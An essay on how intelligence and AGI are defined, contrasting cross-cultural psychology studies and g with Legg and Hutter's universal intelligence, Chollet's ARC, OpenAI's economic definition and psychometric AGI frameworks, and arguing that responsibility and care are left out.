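Near Bagamoyo in Tanzania, Sternberg and colleagues gave 358 schoolchildren a sorting task, a game of Twenty Questions and a set of problems about order (if Ali is taller than Juma and Juma is taller than Musa, who is shortest?). The children then had five to ten minutes of instruction on each test and took it again. A control group of 100 children took the tests twice without instruction.

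The instructed children improved more than the control group. More importantly, their ranking changed. First scores accounted for about 64% of the differences in second scores in the control group (a correlation of about 0.8), but only about 9% among the instructed children (a correlation of about 0.3). Sternberg suggests that the children were not used to Western-style tests and quickly benefited from learning what the testers wanted. Scores after instruction also predicted the children's results on other cognitive measures better than scores before it.

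A ranking of these children by their first attempt would therefore have been stable, but it would largely have reflected something other than their ability. The control group's high correlation would even have made the ranking look trustworthy. This is strong evidence against judging a child's ability from one sitting of an unfamiliar test.

If a little teaching makes the scores better predictors of other cognitive performance, it has probably removed some of the effect of unfamiliarity and brought the scores closer to whatever the tests have in common. A believer in *g* would hope for that, so it is not evidence against *g*. Warne, too, thinks that giving people tests with culturally alien material produces meaningless data.

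### Arithmetic at the market and at school

Studies of street traders come closer to observing ability in everyday use. For *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) posed as customers to five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods in Recife, Brazil. The children answered 98% of 63 questions about prices and change correctly. Within a week, the same interviewers gave them a formal test of 99 questions based on the earlier ones. The children got 74% of the word problems right, but 37% of the calculations presented without any context.

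The children worked in their heads on the street, often multiplying by repeated addition. On paper they tried to follow school procedures and mixed up the rules for adding and multiplying. They always took the informal test first, but that practice should have helped them on the formal one. The effect isn't limited to poor countries. Sternberg cites research by Jean Lave on housewives in Berkeley, California, who could compare prices in a supermarket but could not do the same mathematics as abstract problems in a classroom.

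*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reported on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling. An undercover buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, add them to get 37, and give 163 rupees in change.

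In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the working children got such sums right by the second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, although just 13% had left school before the end of the year when division is taught. In Delhi, the researchers compared working children with schoolchildren.

| Task (Delhi) | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
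|---|---|---|
| Three market sales (a pretend market for the schoolchildren) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Hypothetical sales, pen and paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a market, no pen or paper | 36% | 1% |

Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group. Encouraging the working children, or starting with market problems, lowered the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction. Working children who still attended school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the word problem about a market.

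The title's claim that the skills "do not transfer" is a little too strong. With pen and paper and no time limit, the schoolchildren solved nearly all the hypothetical sales, and did so more often than the working children. The schoolchildren failed when they had to keep several steps in their heads. They also struggled in the pretend market, but the researchers could not rule out that the game had distracted them. The near-perfect Kolkata scores are probably inflated as well. According to the team's earlier *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, the researchers approached 285 children but left out 84 with incomplete data, who had done worse on the market sums.

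These are still very large differences, but they are differences between averages, whereas *g* concerns differences between individuals. Suppose three child stallholders get 9, 8 and 7 out of ten market sums right, and 4, 3 and 2 out of ten school sums. All three do much worse on the school sums, yet the correlation between the two sets of marks is a perfect 1. We therefore can't tell from the gap between market and school scores whether the best calculators at the market were also the best on paper. But an examiner who relied on the school test would have wrongly concluded that most of the Kolkata children could not do arithmetic that they did every day for a living.

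### What goes into the battery

There is good evidence that *g* exists outside the West, and equally good evidence that a test can miss abilities people have. Neither finding settles whether respect or responsibility is part of intelligence. Warne and Burningham searched for data on "cognitive" variables, so they had excluded such qualities, along with data such as which children share their food, before they calculated any correlations.

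Spearman thought it hardly mattered which tests of thinking a psychologist used, because they would all measure *g*. His argument doesn't settle the disagreement with Chewa parents, which is about whether to look beyond such tests when judging intelligence.

Adding measures of responsibility to the battery would not resolve the disagreement. They would probably form their own factor, as social-emotional competence did among the Luo children, and people could still dispute whether to call it intelligence. A strong correlation with the other tests would not resolve it either. Warne notes that video game skill correlates with intelligence test scores, but few people would conclude that a definition of intelligence should mention video games.

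Warne also points out that psychologists in non-Western countries widely use Western-style tests and rarely add components that matter in their own culture, which suggests that they don't find much missing. This is some evidence, since they know both the tests and the culture. But translating an existing test costs far less than developing a new one, and psychologists everywhere learn much the same theories. Their choices may therefore reflect the views of their profession more than those of other people in their culture.

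### Can a statistic replace a definition?

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, reply directly to Warne and Burningham. They write for people who design benchmarks, the standard tests of machine-learning systems, and who must also decide which tasks matter. Intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it. They therefore see falling back on *g* as a failed attempt to avoid an argument about values by switching to a technical term.

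One reason they give is that *g* is only the top level of a hierarchy like that of CHC theory. Researchers disagree about the broad abilities below it, whose number and content depend on the test battery, and some have long worried that *g* itself varies too. This is true, but it doesn't affect Warne's claim, which is only about *g*. It matters more to someone building a test, because measuring *g* requires choosing particular tasks.

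They also argue that the purpose of a test affects what it covers. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic streams, and doctors use cognitive tests to detect dementia. Each use has consequences for the people tested, so choosing what to include is partly an ethical decision. But even if psychologists tested reasoning and vocabulary because they valued them, those values did not make the scores correlate.

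Their argument about validity is more damaging. Psychologists judge a test partly by what it predicts, and Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, wanted it to predict performance in a "larger, more important sphere of activity". Somebody has to decide which activities are important, and measuring how well *g* predicts performance in each one can't settle that. A test that predicts school marks succeeds if school marks are what matters, but Serpell's villagers had other priorities when they chose a child to watch a pot.

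Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li therefore successfully argue that *g* cannot replace a definition of intelligence. They give no reason to doubt that *g* exists or is universal, and their argument doesn't need one. Warne partly agrees, having written with Burningham that whether "intelligence" means the same thing across cultures is "unknowable and probably irrelevant". But in an announcement by Utah Valley University, where they did the research, Warne said that 94 of the 97 datasets "demonstrated the existence of intelligence". Describing the results this way again raises the question of what counts as intelligence.

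The comparison with elves fails for the same reason. Elves don't exist, but when Chewa parents call a reliable child intelligent, the child is in fact reliable and comes back with what they asked for. The parents disagree with Warne about which qualities people should praise as intelligent.

An AI company that models AGI on human test performance can fairly say that the abilities on its list are correlated in people almost everywhere, though this doesn't show that they are correlated in AI models. But the universality of *g* doesn't justify leaving responsibility off the list.

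## What counts as intelligence when AGI is defined by goals, learning or paid work?

Some well-known definitions of machine intelligence are based on how well a system reaches goals, how efficiently it learns, or how much paid work it can do. They don't start from human tests or a list of human abilities, so nobody has to decide whether responsibility belongs on the list. But each definition still needs a rule for how much each task counts, and that rule reflects someone's idea of what matters.

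### Reaching goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. The two computer scientists, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them, such as a game or a physical place. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they work even for agents that can't have a goal explained to them in words, such as a dog, which can be given treats, or a simple program, which can be given numbers. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines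 what earns it.

The measure adds up an agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent
- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far
- μ is one environment
- Σ means adding up over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1
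- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it

Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many, and they favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should also choose the simpler explanation, so their measure has to make that choice succeed on average.

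An invented example with three environments shows how the sum works. The agent earns reward in the first by pressing two buttons alternately, in the second by nursing an elderly patient, and in the third by tricking the same patient out of their savings. The program lengths are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Environment | K | Weight | Nurse's reward | Swindler's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
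| Pressing two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nursing the patient | 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Swindling the patient | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nurse scores 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10 on the buttons and 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 on nursing, for a total of 0.15. The swindler also scores 0.15. A reward of 0.8 adds 0.05 whether it comes from helping the patient or robbing them, because the formula doesn't include what the reward is for.

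The buttons matter more than either. If the swindler's reward for pressing them rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the total would rise by 0.05, as much as nursing adds to the nurse's total. A realistic gap in weight would be much larger. If describing a patient took only 20 bits more than describing two buttons, nursing would have about a millionth of the buttons' weight. Legg and Hutter can reply that a very high score still requires an agent to do reasonably well in many complex environments, and that an agent that learns well in general should also learn to deal with people.

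*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple explanations may usually be the better guess, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more than success in complicated ones.

Legg and Hutter say that their measure avoids defining intelligence in terms of any particular culture or species because it rests on the theory of computation. They have a good case, since the measure sums an agent's performance across environments, which include both a village where adults reward children for reliable errands and a school that rewards correct spelling. When the psychologist Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as the abilities needed to get on in a particular culture, Legg and Hutter answered that culture is part of the agent's environment.

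Legg and Hutter admit that some bias remains, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the "reference machine" that runs it. In a language with a built-in command for "patient", the nursing environment would have a short description and so a large weight. They expect the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but they had found no elegant way to remove the bias.

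Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say this makes a practical test difficult to build. The definition has mattered more as an idea of what intelligence is than as a way of measuring it.

### Able and indifferent

Legg and Hutter wanted to describe powerful and flexible machines. They argue that consciousness, emotion and similar qualities matter for this purpose only if they measurably affect performance. By the same reasoning, social skill and kindness count only where the environment rewards them.

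There is a good argument for leaving values out like this. To warn people about a very able system that is indifferent to them, we need a word for ability that doesn't imply good conduct. Suppose that a definition of AGI required social responsibility. A machine that could outwit any human negotiator and run a company, but didn't care whom it hurt, would not qualify, so a government that waited for AGI before acting would not respond to it.

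Leaving values out of the definition also leaves open how intelligence relates to morality. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Others suspect that greater understanding tends to make an agent more moral. If the definition of intelligence included morality, the second view would be true by definition, and no evidence about actual machines could count against it.

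People who disagree about values can still agree on what a machine can do. For example, two people who disagree about whether obedience is a virtue or a weakness can both check whether the machine carried out an instruction.

These are strong reasons to have a word for ability alone, but they don't show that the word has to be "intelligence". Chewa speakers can describe a clever child who can't be trusted as having *chenjela* without *tumikila*, even though *nzelu* covers both. A broad definition of AGI could work in the same way if ability and responsibility were reported separately. The argument does count against combining them into a single score, because good conduct could then make up for weak reasoning, or poor conduct could hide strong reasoning.

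Universal intelligence also doesn't fully separate ability from values, because V measures the reward an agent collects, not the reward it could collect if it tried. In the third environment, a nurse who knows how to swindle the patient but refuses gets 0, the same as a nurse who doesn't know how. An agent with scruples therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical agent without them. Legg and Hutter touch on this problem when they discuss which agent would score lowest and set aside those "actively trying to perform badly". A measure of pure ability would have to credit the first nurse with the swindle they declined to commit, but an outside observer would struggle to tell that nurse from an incompetent one.

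### Learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He objects to judging machines by their skill at any particular task, because developers can raise that skill with training data or built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of the program being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

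In simplified form, each task adds the following to a system's score:

value × (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is roughly how far the task departs from what the system has practised. Suppose two learners each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 90. Adding knowledge and practice gives denominators of 20 and 100, so the first learner counts as five times as intelligent on this task. A system that needs 45,000 years of practice scores badly, however well it eventually plays.

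Chollet acknowledges that the "value" term is subjective. No method of learning is best at every possible problem, so a measure must specify which problems it covers. People, for instance, are good at finding their way in two dimensions but very bad at it in four. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents and thinks a test should cover tasks that matter to humans. The paper cites research on Taiwanese ideas of intelligence to show that cultures differ over which abilities make someone intelligent.

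This leaves more room for other concepts of intelligence than Legg and Hutter's weights do. A Chewa parent could give errands a high value, and a child who quickly learned to run them would score well. But the definition would credit the child for learning how to run errands, whether or not the child was willing to run them.

Most of that freedom disappears in the test that Chollet built, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted a test that required only the knowledge people are born with. The list came from the theory of "core knowledge" in developmental psychology and had four parts:

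- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently
- small numbers, including adding and comparing them
- basic geometry, such as distance, direction and being inside or outside something

Chollet's source for the theory, *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007), also proposed a possible fifth system, for representing social partners. Spelke's later *Precis of What Babies Know* counted at least six systems, including one for social beings. Chollet mentions innate social intuition elsewhere in his paper but leaves it off his list. That was defensible in 2019, since Spelke and Kinzler had offered the fifth system only as a possibility, but his list therefore lacks the part of core knowledge closest to what Luo or Chewa adults include in intelligence besides cleverness.

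The original ARC had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, one before and one after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern, another extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, and another picking the object that appears most often. Chollet notes that solving them may not strictly require even the idea of agents with goals.

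The ARC puzzles contain no words or pictures of everyday things, which should reduce the advantage of people from any one culture. But because the test is limited to innate knowledge, it also leaves out everything children learn from their culture, such as how to address an elder or what they owe a hungry grandmother. Chollet also conceded that nobody had yet shown whether success at ARC predicts success at anything else.

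AI systems now score close to the maximum on these tests. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the harder second version and 100% on the third. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.7%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, but 62.7%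 when it could keep only the notes it wrote.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not consider Astra's result proof of it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize is looking into open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself for its next tests. Cooperation, teaching and care are skills that humans acquire, so they fall within its definition even though the games don't test them.

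### Doing paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system learned or whether its abilities resemble a person's. The definition covers a great deal of social skill, because nurses, teachers and salespeople need it for their work. It also covers some reliability, since a clinic won't keep paying a receptionist who forgets appointments.

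The charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform, or how to measure "most". It could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. If work is measured by pay, one banker who earns $500,000 a year counts as much as 20 care workers who earn $25,000 each.

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for commercial rights to its technology, but would lose those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the meaning of AGI in the contract changed. According to documents reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its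 earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", which is presumably why the companies chose it. It makes little sense as a description of intelligence, because it measures what a company can charge more than what its system can do. A narrow system that only sold advertising could pass if it sold enough, and a system that could do every job would fail if competition forced its price down to cost.

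In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but new terms replaced that arrangement in April 2026. Under these terms, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though no longer exclusively, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI's statement in September that AGI might have arrived therefore apparently had no effect on what it owed Microsoft. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April put less emphasis on AGI than its charter had.

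Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares a company that writes its own criterion for AGI to a firm that writes the safety standard it has to meet. The standard may be sound, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it. Aguilera Briones also applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but failed under one based on efficient learning. Under the economic definition, it could not be clearly judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The result for efficient learning relied partly on ARC scores that AI systems have since far surpassed, so it may not hold today.

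Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered "AGI" an imprecise term that had attracted too much hype. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. The system could work alone on a task for days or weeks, as a capable employee would, and ask for clarification when needed. The essay was largely about how AI might speed up science and medicine, which explains the choice of fields. The comparison with an employee resembles the Chewa test of sending a child on an errand, but it concerns whether the work gets done, not whether the worker cares about the person who asked.

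### Whose work counts

On the most obvious reading of the charter, "economically valuable work" includes a nanny's work but not a grandmother's unpaid care for the same child. It also excludes the work of a father who teaches his daughter to farm, or of a neighbour who settles a quarrel or helps to organise a funeral. The Luo boy who sold charcoal to feed his family did economically valuable work when he made and sold it, but not when he took the money home.

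OpenAI could reply that unpaid work has economic value too. Economists sometimes estimate that value by what it would cost to hire someone to do the work. At $20 an hour, a daughter who spends 30 hours a week caring for her father does work worth $600 a week. If the charter's phrase includes such work, AGI becomes much harder to achieve, because washing and lifting a frail person requires a body as well as a mind. The charter's wording allows either reading, but the $100 billion criterion excluded unpaid care because it brings a company no profit.

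Even under the broader reading, care counts only as a service. Hiring someone to sit with the father might cost $20 an hour, but he may want his daughter there because she is his daughter. In many of the societies described earlier, people praise a child for helping without being asked, and a price for the help doesn't reflect whether anyone had to ask.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* suggests why the company might not mind leaving responsibility out of its definition of AGI. It assigns "values, taste, care, and responsibility" to the people who work with AI and decide what is worth doing, so on that view the system doesn't need to supply them. But OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous", and the more a system does without asking anyone, the fewer chances people have to exercise that responsibility.

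Counting only paid work is the right choice for some purposes. A finance ministry that wants to know when AI will affect wages and tax revenue needs a definition based on paid jobs, and including unpaid work, such as the childcare grandmothers do, would make it less useful. The same definition would not be much help to a family deciding whether to leave a child with a machine.

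## What counts as intelligence when AGI is defined by human psychology?

Another way to define AGI is to list the mental abilities that psychologists have found in humans, test an AI system on each one and compare the results with a human standard. Researchers have to choose which abilities to list and which humans set the standard, and both choices depend on an idea of what intelligence is.

### The *Sparks* paper and its source

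In 2023, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed the first signs of AGI because it could solve new and difficult problems in fields as different as mathematics, law and medicine. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

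Bubeck's team took its definition of intelligence from a statement drafted by Linda Gottfredson, the psychologist who later accused Sternberg's group of selective reporting. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson (1994) called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly. The *Wall Street Journal* published the statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book about intelligence and class in the United States.

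Only the first of the statement's 25 points gives this definition. Others report that black and Hispanic Americans had lower average IQ scores than white Americans. Gottfredson wrote that there was no definitive explanation for these gaps, but that genetics could be involved. She invited 131 academics to sign, and 52 did. Another 48 declined, seven of them because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream.

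The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the citation. The notes to an April 2023 episode of their podcast (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2023) link to a reprint of the statement. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, Bender and Hanna (2025) report that they told Bubeck what the statement contained, and that the team quickly removed both the citation and the definition. They consider the whole project of identifying general intelligence to be racist, and Bender (2026) describes the idea of intelligence in humans as "based on race science".

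The definition doesn't mention race, and someone could accept it while rejecting everything else in the statement. Bender and Hanna have a stronger case against the scholarship of the paper that announced the first signs of general intelligence than against the definition it used. The paper's only source from psychology for that definition was a single newspaper statement.

Even if the citation is dropped, Gottfredson's signatories are still part of the history of AGI definitions. Raymond Cattell and John Carroll both signed the statement, and AI researchers have since based a definition of AGI on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is partly named after them. But CHC theory rests on correlations between test scores, which other researchers can recalculate whatever they think of the statement.

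Gottfredson's statement also acknowledges that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, character or personality. It describes IQ as strongly related to performance in education and military training, moderately to social competence, and only modestly to obeying the law. If that is right, a high score is a poor guide to whether a person is responsible, and a definition of AGI modelled on such tests will leave out responsibility unless someone adds it.

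### Intelligence, empire and eugenics

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) gives a longer history of how people have used intelligence to justify power. Aristotle argued that people with more reason were born to rule and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans put more weight on piety and birth. Aristotle's argument became useful again in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. By the nineteenth century, nearly every European or North American thinker who wrote about race claimed that white people were intellectually superior, and scientists measured skulls to try to prove it.

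The skull measurements did not support the ranking, and researchers turned to measuring ability directly. The English scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was hereditary and wanted to discourage people he considered inferior from having children. American psychologists in the eugenics movement later turned Binet's test for struggling pupils into a scale for ranking everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman, predicted "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence" before running the experiments meant to look for them.

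During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book that ranked races by intelligence and contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that the analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave does not think this history discredits intelligence testing as a whole, takes no side on the science of general intelligence and does not want to abandon the word "intelligence". That seems right, because the motives of a test's designer, eugenicist or well-meaning, do not determine whether the test is sound.

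People who ranked others by intelligence have often ranked highest themselves, which gives us a reason to check who wrote a test's questions and whose education they reward. This applies to tests of AI too, because a scale that marks "human level" also implies that some people fall below it.

Cave also thinks that people who write about AI overrate intelligence. In 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century would have given more credit to hard work and thrift. He also quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests do not measure altruism or social adroitness.

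In the conversation *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence*, Cave and Cammers-Goodwin (2024) discuss why the technology industry's ideal of intelligence has so little room for emotion or caring. The industry may hold that ideal, but the American public's idea of an intelligent person in 1981 had a social side.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and how many kinds of task they can do. They placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". They thought a later level, "Competent AGI", matched what most people had meant by AGI. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Morris's team wanted tests to reflect what people value besides money, but left out physical tasks without explaining why.

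A rating of this kind needs a list of abilities to test. Two later frameworks supply one.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The 33 contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI.

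| Domain | What it covers, with weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2%, science 2%, social science 2%, history 2%, culture 2% | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1%, comprehension 3%, writing 3%, English usage 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, 2% each | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2%, induction 4%, theory of mind 2%, planning 1%, adaptation 1% | 0% | 7% |
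| Working memory | Text 2%, sound 2%, vision 4%, combining them 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Associations 4%, stories and events 3%, exact recall 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Fluency 6%, not making things up 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perception 4%, generation 3%, reasoning 2%, scanning 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4%, voice 3%, phonetics 1%, rhythm 1%, musical judgement 1% | 0% | 6% |
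| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1% each | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, so neither score describes current systems. The project's website gives no scores for later models.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or feels, is the only item in the table that is plainly about other people. In one example, a shopper called Mary takes a can of crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Theory of mind is worth 2% of the score, which is as much as calculus, less than English usage, and the same as two speed tasks combined that measure how quickly a system reacts to a signal.

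Hendrycks and colleagues reply that interpersonal skills are spread across the domains. They count understanding how others feel as part of common sense, and recognising emotion in faces as part of describing images. The reply is fair, since someone looking only for the word "social" would miss these skills. But common sense, visual perception and theory of mind together make up only 8% of the total, and much of that isn't social, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

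The social items also test whether a system understands people more than whether it can deal with them. A system does not have to settle a quarrel, teach a child or persuade anyone. The closest item is the voice test, which partly measures whether a system can hold a conversation without long pauses or too many interruptions.

The definition includes some morality. To earn the 2% for common sense, a system must score more than 80% on a test of everyday moral judgements and pass a test about physical objects, with no partial credit. One sample question is whether people would typically get angry at someone who burned children for fun. This tests part of moral competence, but a dishonest person could answer it as well as anyone, so it doesn't test whether the system acts on its judgement.

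Because AGI requires a score of 100%, every ability on the list is a requirement, however few points it carries. A system that could do everything except theory of mind would score 98% and still not qualify. The weights only affect the scores of systems that fall short of 100%. Responsibility isn't on the list, so a system can reach 100% without it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call equal weighting one of many reasonable choices and warn that a single total can hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores. The profile would make poor theory of mind easy to see, but it wouldn't show whether a system was trustworthy.

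### Whose education?

Most of the definition's knowledge tests use Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students can take for college credit. A system earns points by scoring a 5, the top mark. Students who score a 5 are often in roughly the top fifth of those taking the exam, who are already a selected group.

The four history subjects are European history, US history, world history and art history. A top mark in any two earns the full 2%, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for a fair amount of knowledge, not knowledge of every subject. A system could therefore get full marks with European and US history alone, without knowing anything about Kenya. The sample questions are somewhat broader and cover the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes. In the culture questions, the system has to name the president of the United States and give the next word in the song "White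 Christmas".

Hendrycks and colleagues describe these culture examples as US-centric. They also say their examples in general are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and suggest that other researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures. That would solve part of the problem. A version for Luo speakers could test Dholuo usage instead of English and ask about East African history, but it would keep the same ten domains and so would still not measure respect or a readiness to share.

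The American content may also matter less for an AI system than for a person. A French professor who knew no English would lose 3% for English usage alone. But language models learn from text in many languages and about many places, and GPT-5 got full marks for history. The content shows more about who counts as well educated than about AI systems.

Many university graduates would probably fail this test, which requires top marks in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, as well as calculus and a good sense of rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated" to mean someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not someone with a degree. They also say they are describing abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not everything such people know between them. Each ability may be common among educated people, but few people are likely to have them all.

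On their podcast that December, Bender and Hanna (2025) repeated other researchers' criticism that AGI is an "unscoped technology", too vague to be a valid engineering goal, and accused Hendrycks and colleagues of trying to cover up the flaw. The criticism fits the *Sparks* paper better than the Hendrycks definition. A definition with named exams and pass marks has a scope, and critics can object to particular items in it.

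Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "pandemic AI", which could create a dangerous pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or banks. They note that either could arrive before AGI. A narrow definition of AGI therefore need not make people overlook other dangers.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give social ability a more prominent place in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their Google DeepMind framework draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Its standard is explicitly human, although one of its contributors, Shane Legg, had earlier worked with Hutter on a measure of intelligence that did not depend on any particular species.

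The framework starts with eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements and other actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habit

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately.

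Social cognition has three parts. Social perception means reading faces, tones of voice and body language. Theory of mind means the same as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues. Social skills are the ability to understand social norms and act on them, and include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that people could see deception and persuasion as harmful abilities in some contexts.

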